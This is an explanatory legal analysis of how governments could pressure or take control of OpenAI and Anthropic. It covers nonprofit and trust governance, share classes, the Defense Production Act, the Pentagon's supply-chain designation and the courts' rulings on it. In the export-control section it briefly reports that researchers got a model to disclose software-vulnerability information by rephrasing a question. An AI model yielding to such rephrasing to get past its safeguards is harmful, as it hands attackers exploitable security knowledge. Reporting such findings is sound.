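OpenAI's founding documents commit the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and no one has a special claim to speak for humanity. If everyone could sue, the Foundation would face many lawsuits from people with incompatible ideas of what benefits humanity. The law avoids this by having a public official enforce the commitment. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. In California, a statute gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities, including those from other states that do business or hold assets there. The Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco, so it answers to both attorneys general.

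Private people can sometimes sue as "relators", with the attorney general's permission. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, asked California's attorney general for that status and was refused. OpenAI reported the refusal to the federal court hearing his lawsuit in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk still got a trial in 2026 on claims of his own. Someone whose only connection with OpenAI is wanting it to keep to its mission would have much more trouble bringing a case, and normally could not force an attorney general to act.

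Bonta and Jennings are state officials, so this arrangement offers some protection against federal pressure. If a federal agency asks the Foundation to agree to something, the directors' duties under state charity law apply in full, and an attorney general can sue them for accepting too little in return. A valid federal order would override those duties, so the agency would have a reason to issue one, rather than ask, if a statute allowed it.

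The memorandum works less well if the threat comes from the state itself. It mixes the interests of humanity with those of California. It opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first promise is to keep its headquarters in the state. A future attorney general who wanted influence over OpenAI's models could threaten to investigate the directors, or offer to release OpenAI from the memorandum in exchange for cooperation. The two parties can end the memorandum by written consent alone, and it doesn't mention a judge or a public hearing.

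The Foundation would have some defenses. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to the board's duty to advance the mission, so OpenAI could leave after 21 days' notice. California would still have some authority as long as the Foundation had assets or business there. Delaware's attorney general could also object to a bargain between OpenAI and California. If both states wanted the same thing, however, only the Foundation's directors would still have a clear right to enforce the mission.

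### A federal request for the appointment power

Suppose a federal agency offers OpenAI protection from lawsuits and $10 billion in funding if the Foundation hands over its Class N stock. No court has considered such an offer, so any analysis has to rely on the agreements and general principles of charity and corporate law.

The Foundation's board would have to agree to the deal. If it decides by ordinary majority, six of its eleven members could approve the deal even if Kolter and Christiano both opposed it. The company's board and stockholders would vote only if the deal also required something from them, such as an amendment to the certificate. The deal would not need approval from California or Delaware.

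The Foundation would, however, have to give California 21 days' notice of a "change of control". The memorandum does not define the term, but it almost certainly covers a transfer of the power to appoint the whole board. The notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. If the agency classified the terms of the deal, the Foundation might be unable to disclose them to a state official, in which case the 21 days would never start. Even with full disclosure, the period would be very short. Jennings spent more than a year reviewing the 2025 restructuring, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. An attorney general who had doubts would probably have to ask a judge to pause the deal to allow time to examine it.

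Bonta could bring that request in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names. Jennings, or a Foundation director who had voted against the deal, could sue the directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery for breaching their duties to the nonprofit. If any of them also sued the agency, the agency could move the case to federal court and might claim immunity. Microsoft could object if its contracts with OpenAI gave it grounds, but owning shares would not entitle it to enforce the Foundation's purpose. Employees and members of the public would need an attorney general's permission to sue on the charity's behalf.

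The states' best argument would be that the power to appoint the board belongs to a charity, but the funding would go to the company. As a 26% stockholder, the charity would gain at most about $2.6 billion from a $10 billion grant, and the other stockholders would gain the rest. Nine of the directors voting for the deal would also be directors of the company. If the legal protection covered them personally, a judge would have even less reason to defer to them.

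In their defense, the directors could argue that a public agency was better placed than a private board to make AGI benefit everyone, or that refusing would lead to a federal order on worse terms. A court might accept either argument if the directors had taken independent advice and obtained written guarantees about how the agency would use its power. The states would therefore have a good chance of delaying the deal and getting better terms for the Foundation, but a weaker chance of stopping the deal.

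A completed deal might still leave the agency without full control over model releases. The Foundation's approval rights would end when it gave up the Class N stock, but the safety committee's power to halt releases does not depend on that stock. OpenAI promised California that the Foundation and the company would sign a separate contract giving the committee that power. If they have signed it, the Foundation could sue the company for releasing a model over the committee's objection, even after the agency had replaced all the company's directors. A careful agency would ask for that contract to end too, and the Foundation would then have to notify California again.

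## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its share classes

The OpenAI Foundation, which two attorneys general supervise, owns roughly a quarter of the company it oversees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) owns a single share with no claim on profits. Because the LTBT is a purpose trust and not a charity, it may have no public official supervising it. Its power comes from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and its own trust agreement. Anthropic rewrote the certificate for its stock-market listing in November 2026, so some well-known descriptions of the trust are out of date.

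### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Two are investments, one with votes and one without. The other three carry no financial rights and exist only to distribute control of the company. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes all five classes, and the final version adds the number of board seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
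|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
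| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Full |

Class N at Anthropic has almost nothing in common with Class N at OpenAI, which appoints OpenAI's whole board.

These share classes make it hard to gain control of Anthropic by buying its stock on the market. A government that bought every Class A share would still lose any general vote in which the founders opposed it, by 49.9% to 50.1%, and could not elect any director without them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic also could not dilute the founders' voting power by selling more Class A stock.

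The large technology companies that finance Anthropic have even less say. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google held 13.4%, both as Class N holders. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing.

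Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A government that bought Google's stake would therefore probably get votes that Google never had.

### The founders' share

The seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, hold the Class F share through a limited liability company. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve the plan.

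A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the share. If they cannot agree, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. A deadlock would therefore leave the decision to public shareholders, which could matter a great deal if a government had been buying stock.

Suppose stockholders must vote on an amendment that gives a federal agency a veto over model releases. Three founders support it, three oppose it and one will not commit. The Class F votes then follow the Class A votes, so whoever holds most of the Class A stock decides the outcome. If all of Amazon's and Google's shares are Class N, Class A makes up at most 72% of Anthropic's investment stock, and a buyer would need no more than about 36% of the company to hold a majority of Class A. That would still cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The board would also have to propose the amendment first, and the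 directors elected by the trust could refuse.

Dario Amodei has some additional influence over stockholder votes because two irrevocable proxies let him vote the shares of two charities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proxies are among the 33 exhibits to the prospectus.

The Class F share lapses once the number of remaining founders has stayed below three for 90 days. At least five of the seven would have to leave, which seems unlikely in ordinary business but is more likely in a takeover. A government could ask for particular founders to leave as part of an agreement, or deny them the security clearances they needed to supervise classified work.

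According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of similar size after the share lapses, with directors serving three-year terms. Companies once used staggered boards like this to slow hostile takeovers. If Anthropic spreads the three ordinary seats across the three groups, a government with most of the Class A stock would need three annual elections to fill them all. The staggered terms would do little to slow a government that had acquired the Class T share, if that share still carried the power to remove four directors as well as elect them.

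### Who the trustees are and who chooses them

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was joining. In October the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026).

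Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. They must give advance notice of new trustees to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board, whose members include Daniela Amodei, a founder. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but Amodei can serve because the trust elects most of the board, which makes Anthropic an exempt "controlled company".

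The short terms also give the trustees a simple way to remove a colleague, since they can decline to renew the appointment and wait at most a year. In a trust with four members, any three could do this. A government that wanted to change the trust's direction without breaking any rule would need to persuade three trustees, who could then replace the fourth and fill the empty seat.

Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would make no money if a government paid a high price for its shares. This makes them better placed than most directors to judge such an offer. But a government can offer other benefits, such as public office. Former officials may also be especially ready to accept the government's account of what national security requires, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists national security among the trustees' areas of expertise.

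In Fortune (2026), Harvard's Jesse Fried said that anyone designing such arrangements for the long term must "imagine successors who are not as congenial". Such successors are hard to guard against in a body that chooses its own members, and the trustees' independence from stockholders and politicians protects bad trustees as much as good ones.

The law provides some check on the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (John Morley and colleagues, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust agreement let the company enforce the trust, as well as groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company's equity for long enough. If those terms still apply, investors who first bought shares at the listing may have to wait before suing. The company could sue at once, but its board would have to approve the lawsuit, and the trustees choose most of the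 board.

### What the trustees hear and what they can decide

According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have no direct say over whether Anthropic signs a Pentagon contract or releases a model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, nevertheless said that the trust could stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be right, because four of the seven directors are enough to defeat most proposals and the trustees can replace directors who will not vote to do so.

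The trust loses that majority if one of its four seats is empty, because it then has three directors and the ordinary stockholders have three. Zinner reports that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement, so the trustees may be unable to fill it alone. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. The trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to for at least four months, during which the chief executive could break a tie under the certificate then in force.

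The same certificate required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. These are two of the most likely steps in a takeover, and the notice would give the trustees time to lobby or replace their directors. Those directors could then vote the transaction down if it needed the company's approval, but the board might have no vote if stockholders were selling their own shares to a government.

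Notice is also less useful when the government acts without the company's help. An agency that seized a data center would have no duty to warn the trust, since the certificate binds Anthropic and not the government. A secrecy order might also forbid Anthropic to warn the trust. An agency that used a model on Anthropic's own computers might argue that nobody had transferred anything.

OpenAI's equivalent is stronger in one respect, because the OpenAI Foundation must give 21 days' notice of a change of control to California's attorney general, who has the power to sue. Anthropic's notice went to the trustees, who may have nobody else to ask for help.

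### How the trust can be changed or ended

Anthropic's founders designed the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. In their 2023 account, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it. One, which they called "a kind of failsafe", was a vote by a supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees' consent. This protected investors from trustees who used their power badly, but it also let enough investors dismantle the trust.

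The size of that supermajority became public only when someone obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, there were two routes, one depending on holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock and the other requiring 85% of the company's total voting power. These thresholds applied from November 2025, a year after the final stage in the planned expansion of the trust's power. The 85% figure still appears in descriptions of the trust.

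Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation in September 2026, so the earlier description of it no longer applies, and loops found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Any means of dismantling the trust without its consent, loops concluded, must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

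The trust agreement became public on 26 October, when Anthropic filed it with the prospectus, along with an agreement among the founders and new certificate and bylaw documents. One of the ten main points in Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The new share classes fit Mowshowitz's reading. Class E lets employees vote only on specified protections, and the company would have little reason to create it unless something important required their agreement. If he is right, the failsafe has passed from investors to insiders, and public stockholders could not use it without the founders, however many shares they held.

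His summary does not specify what majority employees would need, or whether founders and employees could abolish the trust or only reverse particular decisions. The trust agreement and certificate govern both points, and neither can be inferred from the older thresholds. Even if an 85% rule had survived in the new documents, it would work differently now. The founders' 50.1% would need support from about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%, and nobody could reach it without the founders.

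At least one relevant document may still be secret. The pre-listing certificate referred to a "Voting Agreement" to which the trust was a party, and loops suggested it might commit the trustees to appointing directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Companies often end such agreements when they list their shares, so it may have expired. If it is still in force, the trustees could have less freedom to choose directors than the certificate implies.

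A failsafe held by founders and employees would be an obstacle to a government that had acquired the founders' share but not the staff's cooperation, since thousands of employees are harder to pressure than seven founders. But Rijo reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E shares. If a government's own AI program counted as a competitor, the government could reduce the number of employees who can vote by hiring some of them away.

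The founders and most employees might want a deal with the government if, for instance, they believed that cooperation was the only way to keep less careful developers from getting ahead. The trustees could tell their directors to refuse, but the founders and employees could then overrule the trustees, so the trust would be weakest when an independent opinion was most valuable.

### If the Class T share leaves the trust

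The Class T share is the most useful thing a government could acquire at Anthropic, because a single share elects a majority of the board. Anthropic has considered what would happen if the trust lost the share. According to KSL, directors would have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if the share passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. According to the prospectus, plans of this kind are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

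No court has interpreted this provision, so its effect must be inferred from general principles of Delaware law. It applies to the directors, and the new holder of the share can still elect anyone. Anthropic's directors already have the balancing duty of any public benefit corporation (PBC), whoever elected them. Unless the provision is stricter than that duty, it does little more than confirm that the duty continues.

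The harder problem is finding someone to enforce it. Suppose a federal agency acquires the Class T share and elects four directors, who approve the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance. These are the people who might object:

- **The trust** would no longer own a share and so could not sue as a stockholder. It could challenge the way the agency had obtained the share, but not the new directors' decisions.
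- **The company** would be under the control of the directors it needed to sue.
- **The other three directors** could vote against the plan and demand information. A director who owns no stock normally can't sue on the company's behalf, however.
- **The founders** could not rely on their Class F share, which is a single unlisted share and would not meet the minimum stake for a suit over the balancing duty. Founders with at least $2 million of listed stock could sue as ordinary stockholders.
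- **Public stockholders** who met the same threshold would be the most likely plaintiffs.
- **Employees** would be in the founders' position. Their Class E shares have no market value, but they could pool any Class A stock they owned.

A stockholder who did sue would face a court inclined to defer to the directors, as in any case about the balancing duty. The stockholder's best argument would be that the directors were working for the agency. Delaware directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, even if one stockholder elected them. A director who was also an official of the agency buying the surveillance, or who simply took its instructions, would have an obvious conflict, and the court would have much less reason to defer. An agency with good lawyers would choose private citizens who shared its views as directors, ask them to take independent advice, and have them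 record how they had weighed the public benefit.

The provision would also not by itself stop the agency's directors from proposing to delete Anthropic's public benefit purpose. The founders could defeat that proposal with their 50.1% if they agreed among themselves. If they had deadlocked or their share had lapsed, the Class A holders would decide. The protection against a hostile owner of the Class T share therefore comes mostly from Class F, and it depends on at least three founders remaining.

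The agency might also owe duties to the company and its stockholders. Delaware law sometimes treats an investor who controls the board as a controlling stockholder, and limits its freedom to deal with the company for its own advantage. If the agency were sued for breaching these duties, the federal government would probably claim immunity, and it could try to move the case to federal court. The directors would be easier to sue than the agency that chose them.

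### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* is the best-known criticism of the trust and appeared before the trust's terms were public. It pointed out that Anthropic was taking credit for an independent trust while a supermajority of stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. Nobody outside the company knew how large a supermajority was required or who held the voting shares. If a few large investors together held enough shares, they could end the trust whenever they chose.

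In a partial answer, Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel said that Amazon and Google could not elect directors, and that their shares would not count toward a supermajority to rewrite the trust's rules. He said the same of the votes of investors in an early funding round, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. The critic replied in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that this did not explain who held the votes or how that might change.

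The listing has settled most of this. The founders hold the votes, and investors have much less chance of overriding the trust than the critic feared. The trust agreement is also now public. Anthropic filed it four days after Bilanz called the trust opaque.

But the listing also strengthened a different criticism, that a trust founders and employees can overrule is a poor check on them, and they are the people most likely to make an agreement with a government in a crisis. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees focused on governance might, for example, insist on a properly documented agreement with the Pentagon without asking whether the models were safe enough for the purpose.

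The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the failsafe he describes needs the founders' votes as well as the employees'.

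It is harder to predict whether the trustees would use their power against a government. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The threat of losing federal contracts or access to chips would be a more severe test. The trustees have no money at stake, but the directors they elect would have to explain the losses to everyone who does, including the employees whose votes might be enough to overrule the trust.

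## Government orders that leave the company in place

Anthropic's share classes make the company hard to buy, but a government can issue orders to it without holding any voting shares. In 2026 the federal government threatened to order Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions, and later imposed an export control that led the company to take two models offline.

### Why a valid order overrides the mission

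The argument that an order overrides a company's mission has four steps:

1. Valid federal law prevails over the state laws that give a certificate of incorporation or a trust agreement its force.
2. Directors may not knowingly break the law, even to serve the company's purpose.
3. The Defense Production Act protects companies that obey an order under it and punishes those that refuse.
4. The Act authorizes the order in question.

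The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid order overrides the state-law duties of directors and trustees at both companies. An official's threat does not override those duties, so they must still weigh the mission until a formal order arrives.

Delaware lets corporations pursue only lawful business. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, the state's Court of Chancery wrote that Delaware law "does not charter law breakers". The rule applies even when breaking the law would be profitable, and there is no obvious reason to make an exception when it would serve a public benefit. A certificate of incorporation also cannot excuse directors from paying damages for knowingly violating the law. Directors who refuse an order because their lawyers advise them it is invalid might not be knowingly violating the law, but they risk a court disagreeing.

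The Defense Production Act is the most likely basis for an order to supply AI. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI relied only on the Act's power to collect information, which is much milder than its power to compel production. Four sections of title 50 of the US Code matter most here:

| Section | What it does | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 4511 | Lets the president put government orders first, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities | 11 December 2026 |
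| 4513 | Punishes willful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both | 11 December 2026 |
| 4556 | Lets the government ask a court to enforce compliance | 11 December 2026 |
| 4557 | Protects those who comply from damages and penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid | None |

The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, even though general federal sentencing law raises the corporate maximum to at least $200,000. Prison is a more serious threat to the people who make the decision. The greatest danger to the company is a court order, because a judge can keep raising the fines for contempt until the company complies.

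The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas successfully used the liability protection in the 1970s, when Eastern Air Lines sued it over jets that arrived late because military orders for the Vietnam War had taken priority. The wording is probably broad enough to also cover a stockholder's claim for damages against directors who obeyed an order at the expense of the public benefit. But it would not cover anything the directors gave the government beyond what the order required, because they would have given it voluntarily.

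The government's power to issue orders under the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, extended it to 11 December. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has extended the Act many times, so a company could not count on a long lapse.

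### An existing product, new terms or a new model

Whether the Defense Production Act authorizes an order depends on what the government demands. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), distinguishes an order for an existing product from an order to change its terms or retrain it. The paper appeared the day after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

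An order for an existing product is the easiest to defend. The government would get Claude, Anthropic's model, on the same terms as other customers but ahead of them. Agencies regularly use this power for defense purchases, including software.

An order to supply the same model without its contractual restrictions is harder to classify. The government would argue that the model had not changed, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein cites another analyst, Charlie Bullock, as saying that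 neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", but thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favors the government.

Evidence from Anthropic's later lawsuit also favors the government on this point. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. This fact helped Anthropic show that it could not sabotage a military system, but in a dispute over the Defense Production Act, the government could use it to argue that Claude without the policy is the same product.

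An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be the hardest to justify under the Defense Production Act, because the result would look like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that if Congress wanted to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Some agencies have nevertheless read the Act as allowing this, and its definition of services includes developing critical technology. The closest analogy is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, but the FBI was relying on a statute that grants much less explicit power than the Act does.

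A promise that exists only in a contract is the most exposed to an order, because a government that can compel a sale on new terms can remove a usage limit without changing the model. A limit that Anthropic had trained into Claude would survive such an order unless the government also demanded retraining. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) argues that removing safety training would produce a fundamentally different system that would behave unpredictably in situations such as targeting. A mission body worried about orders should probably care more about how the company trains its models than about how it words its contracts.

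### Constitutional objections

An order could fall within the Act and still violate the Constitution. The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people express views they reject. If a developer's training choices are expression, an order to retrain Claude to assist with autonomous weapons might be compelled speech. The law is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The objection is weaker against an order that changes only the terms of sale, because such an order affects what the customer may do rather than how the model responds.

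Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive vast powers. The Supreme Court showed similar skepticism in early 2026 when it rejected President Trump's emergency tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that three of the justices saw no exception to the doctrine for national security statutes. However, the Defense Production Act explicitly grants power to direct industry, so the doctrine would matter most if the government demanded something far from an ordinary purchase.

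Lee and colleagues also object on the basis of the limits on presidential power in the steel seizure case and the ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. Anthropic argued that a presidential directive naming it amounted to such a bill. The ban traditionally limits legislatures, so a company would have trouble applying it to an order from the executive.

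Other objections concern how the government acts, such as its failure to give notice or its wish to punish a critic. These helped Anthropic win in San Francisco, but they would not protect a promise for long. A more careful government could give notice, keep its officials off social media and issue the same order.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later developed Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms, but they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

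According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in domestic surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it wanted a different supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

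On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

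At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, whose data centers Anthropic needs to run its models. Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had justified them, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

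The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Other developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, so it could buy AI elsewhere.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and one of the designations on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, MeriTalk reported.

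Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had failed to give it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the government had misused section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model the Pentagon is already using. Michael had also complained that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The ruling left the Pentagon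 free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that no bad motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the rest of his reasoning. Anthropic might be unable to switch off an existing model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever. The lack of advance notice did not matter, because Anthropic had since put its case to the Pentagon and lost. Katsas also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had excluded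 Anthropic for rejecting a contract term and not for its opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 statute covered intentional subversion and deception, not restrictions a supplier enforced openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted in March that the courts would reject the designation. So far, the court in San Francisco has done so, but the one in Washington has not.

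On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Anthropic began December with Lin's judgment against the wider ban and boycott, but still under the designation the D.C. Circuit had upheld.

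If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a strong mission body could hurt a company in military procurement. The majority was concerned about a supplier that insists on limits and also controls how future versions behave. A trust that can replace the directors who set those limits adds to the Pentagon's uncertainty about future versions. A limit in the certificate of incorporation could hurt the company more, because its executives could not drop it during negotiations. No court has applied the decision to a company's governance, and the full court may overturn it.

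### The part played by Anthropic's board and trust

Executives appear to have handled the dispute. Amodei negotiated with Michael by email, met Hegseth together with Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and announced the company's refusal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not mention the board or the LTBT in its account of the undisputed facts. This is only weak evidence that they were not involved, because the case concerned the government's conduct and nobody needed to prove who had approved Anthropic's actions. It is not publicly known whether the directors voted on the refusal or whether anyone consulted the trustees.

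Anthropic's mission clearly played a part in its refusal. The company argued that removing the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". After it refused, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Its status as a public benefit corporation gave its directors a good defense against any stockholder who sued over the cost of refusing.

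The dispute is therefore some evidence that a mission-bound company can refuse a government even when refusing does the company great harm. It does not show whether the trust could have made the company refuse, because Amodei wanted to refuse anyway. A better test of the trust's power would be a case in which the trustees opposed an agreement that the chief executive wanted to sign.

### The export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

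Unlike the threat to use the Defense Production Act, an export control in June 2026 directly restricted who could use Anthropic's products. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on 12 June Anthropic announced that it was taking both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that the control followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Amazon's researchers had found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took this finding to the White House.

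Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find them without any such trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for any model that writes secure code. Anthropic also sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case against the restriction, which proved temporary.

The government had not banned Americans from using the models, but a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a product from everyone, and mistakes can be costly. The usual basis for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The act also exempts the department's decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still argue that the department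 had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, but it could not bring the claim of arbitrary decision-making that helped Anthropic before Judge Lin.

An order to withhold a model threatens safety commitments much less than an order to supply one, because the company can obey without breaking any of its promises. Withholding a model can still harm the company's mission. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, pointed out that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so the order could hurt defenders as well as attackers. A trust might therefore want the company to contest an export control, but the trust's power over the board would not let the company ignore one.

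### What a mission body can still decide

Suppose Harrow AI, which has a rule against automated targeting, receives an order under the Defense Production Act to supply its current model for that purpose. If the order is valid, Harrow's trust cannot lawfully tell the directors to defy it. But the trust chooses most of the directors, who must decide whether to comply, negotiate, sue or withdraw the model.

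Directors have some discretion in how they comply with an order. Harrow's directors could supply exactly what the order describes. They would have a legal reason to refuse anything more, because the Act protects only what the order requires. Directors who cared less about the mission might use the order as an excuse for a much wider partnership.

The government may also prefer negotiation to a court ruling on how far the Act extends. Rozenshtein suggests that a threat could be meant to exploit this legal uncertainty, since a company may give in before any court decides. A determined board can also use the uncertainty to bargain. Harrow might, for example, agree to drop a lawsuit if the military promised that a person would approve each target.

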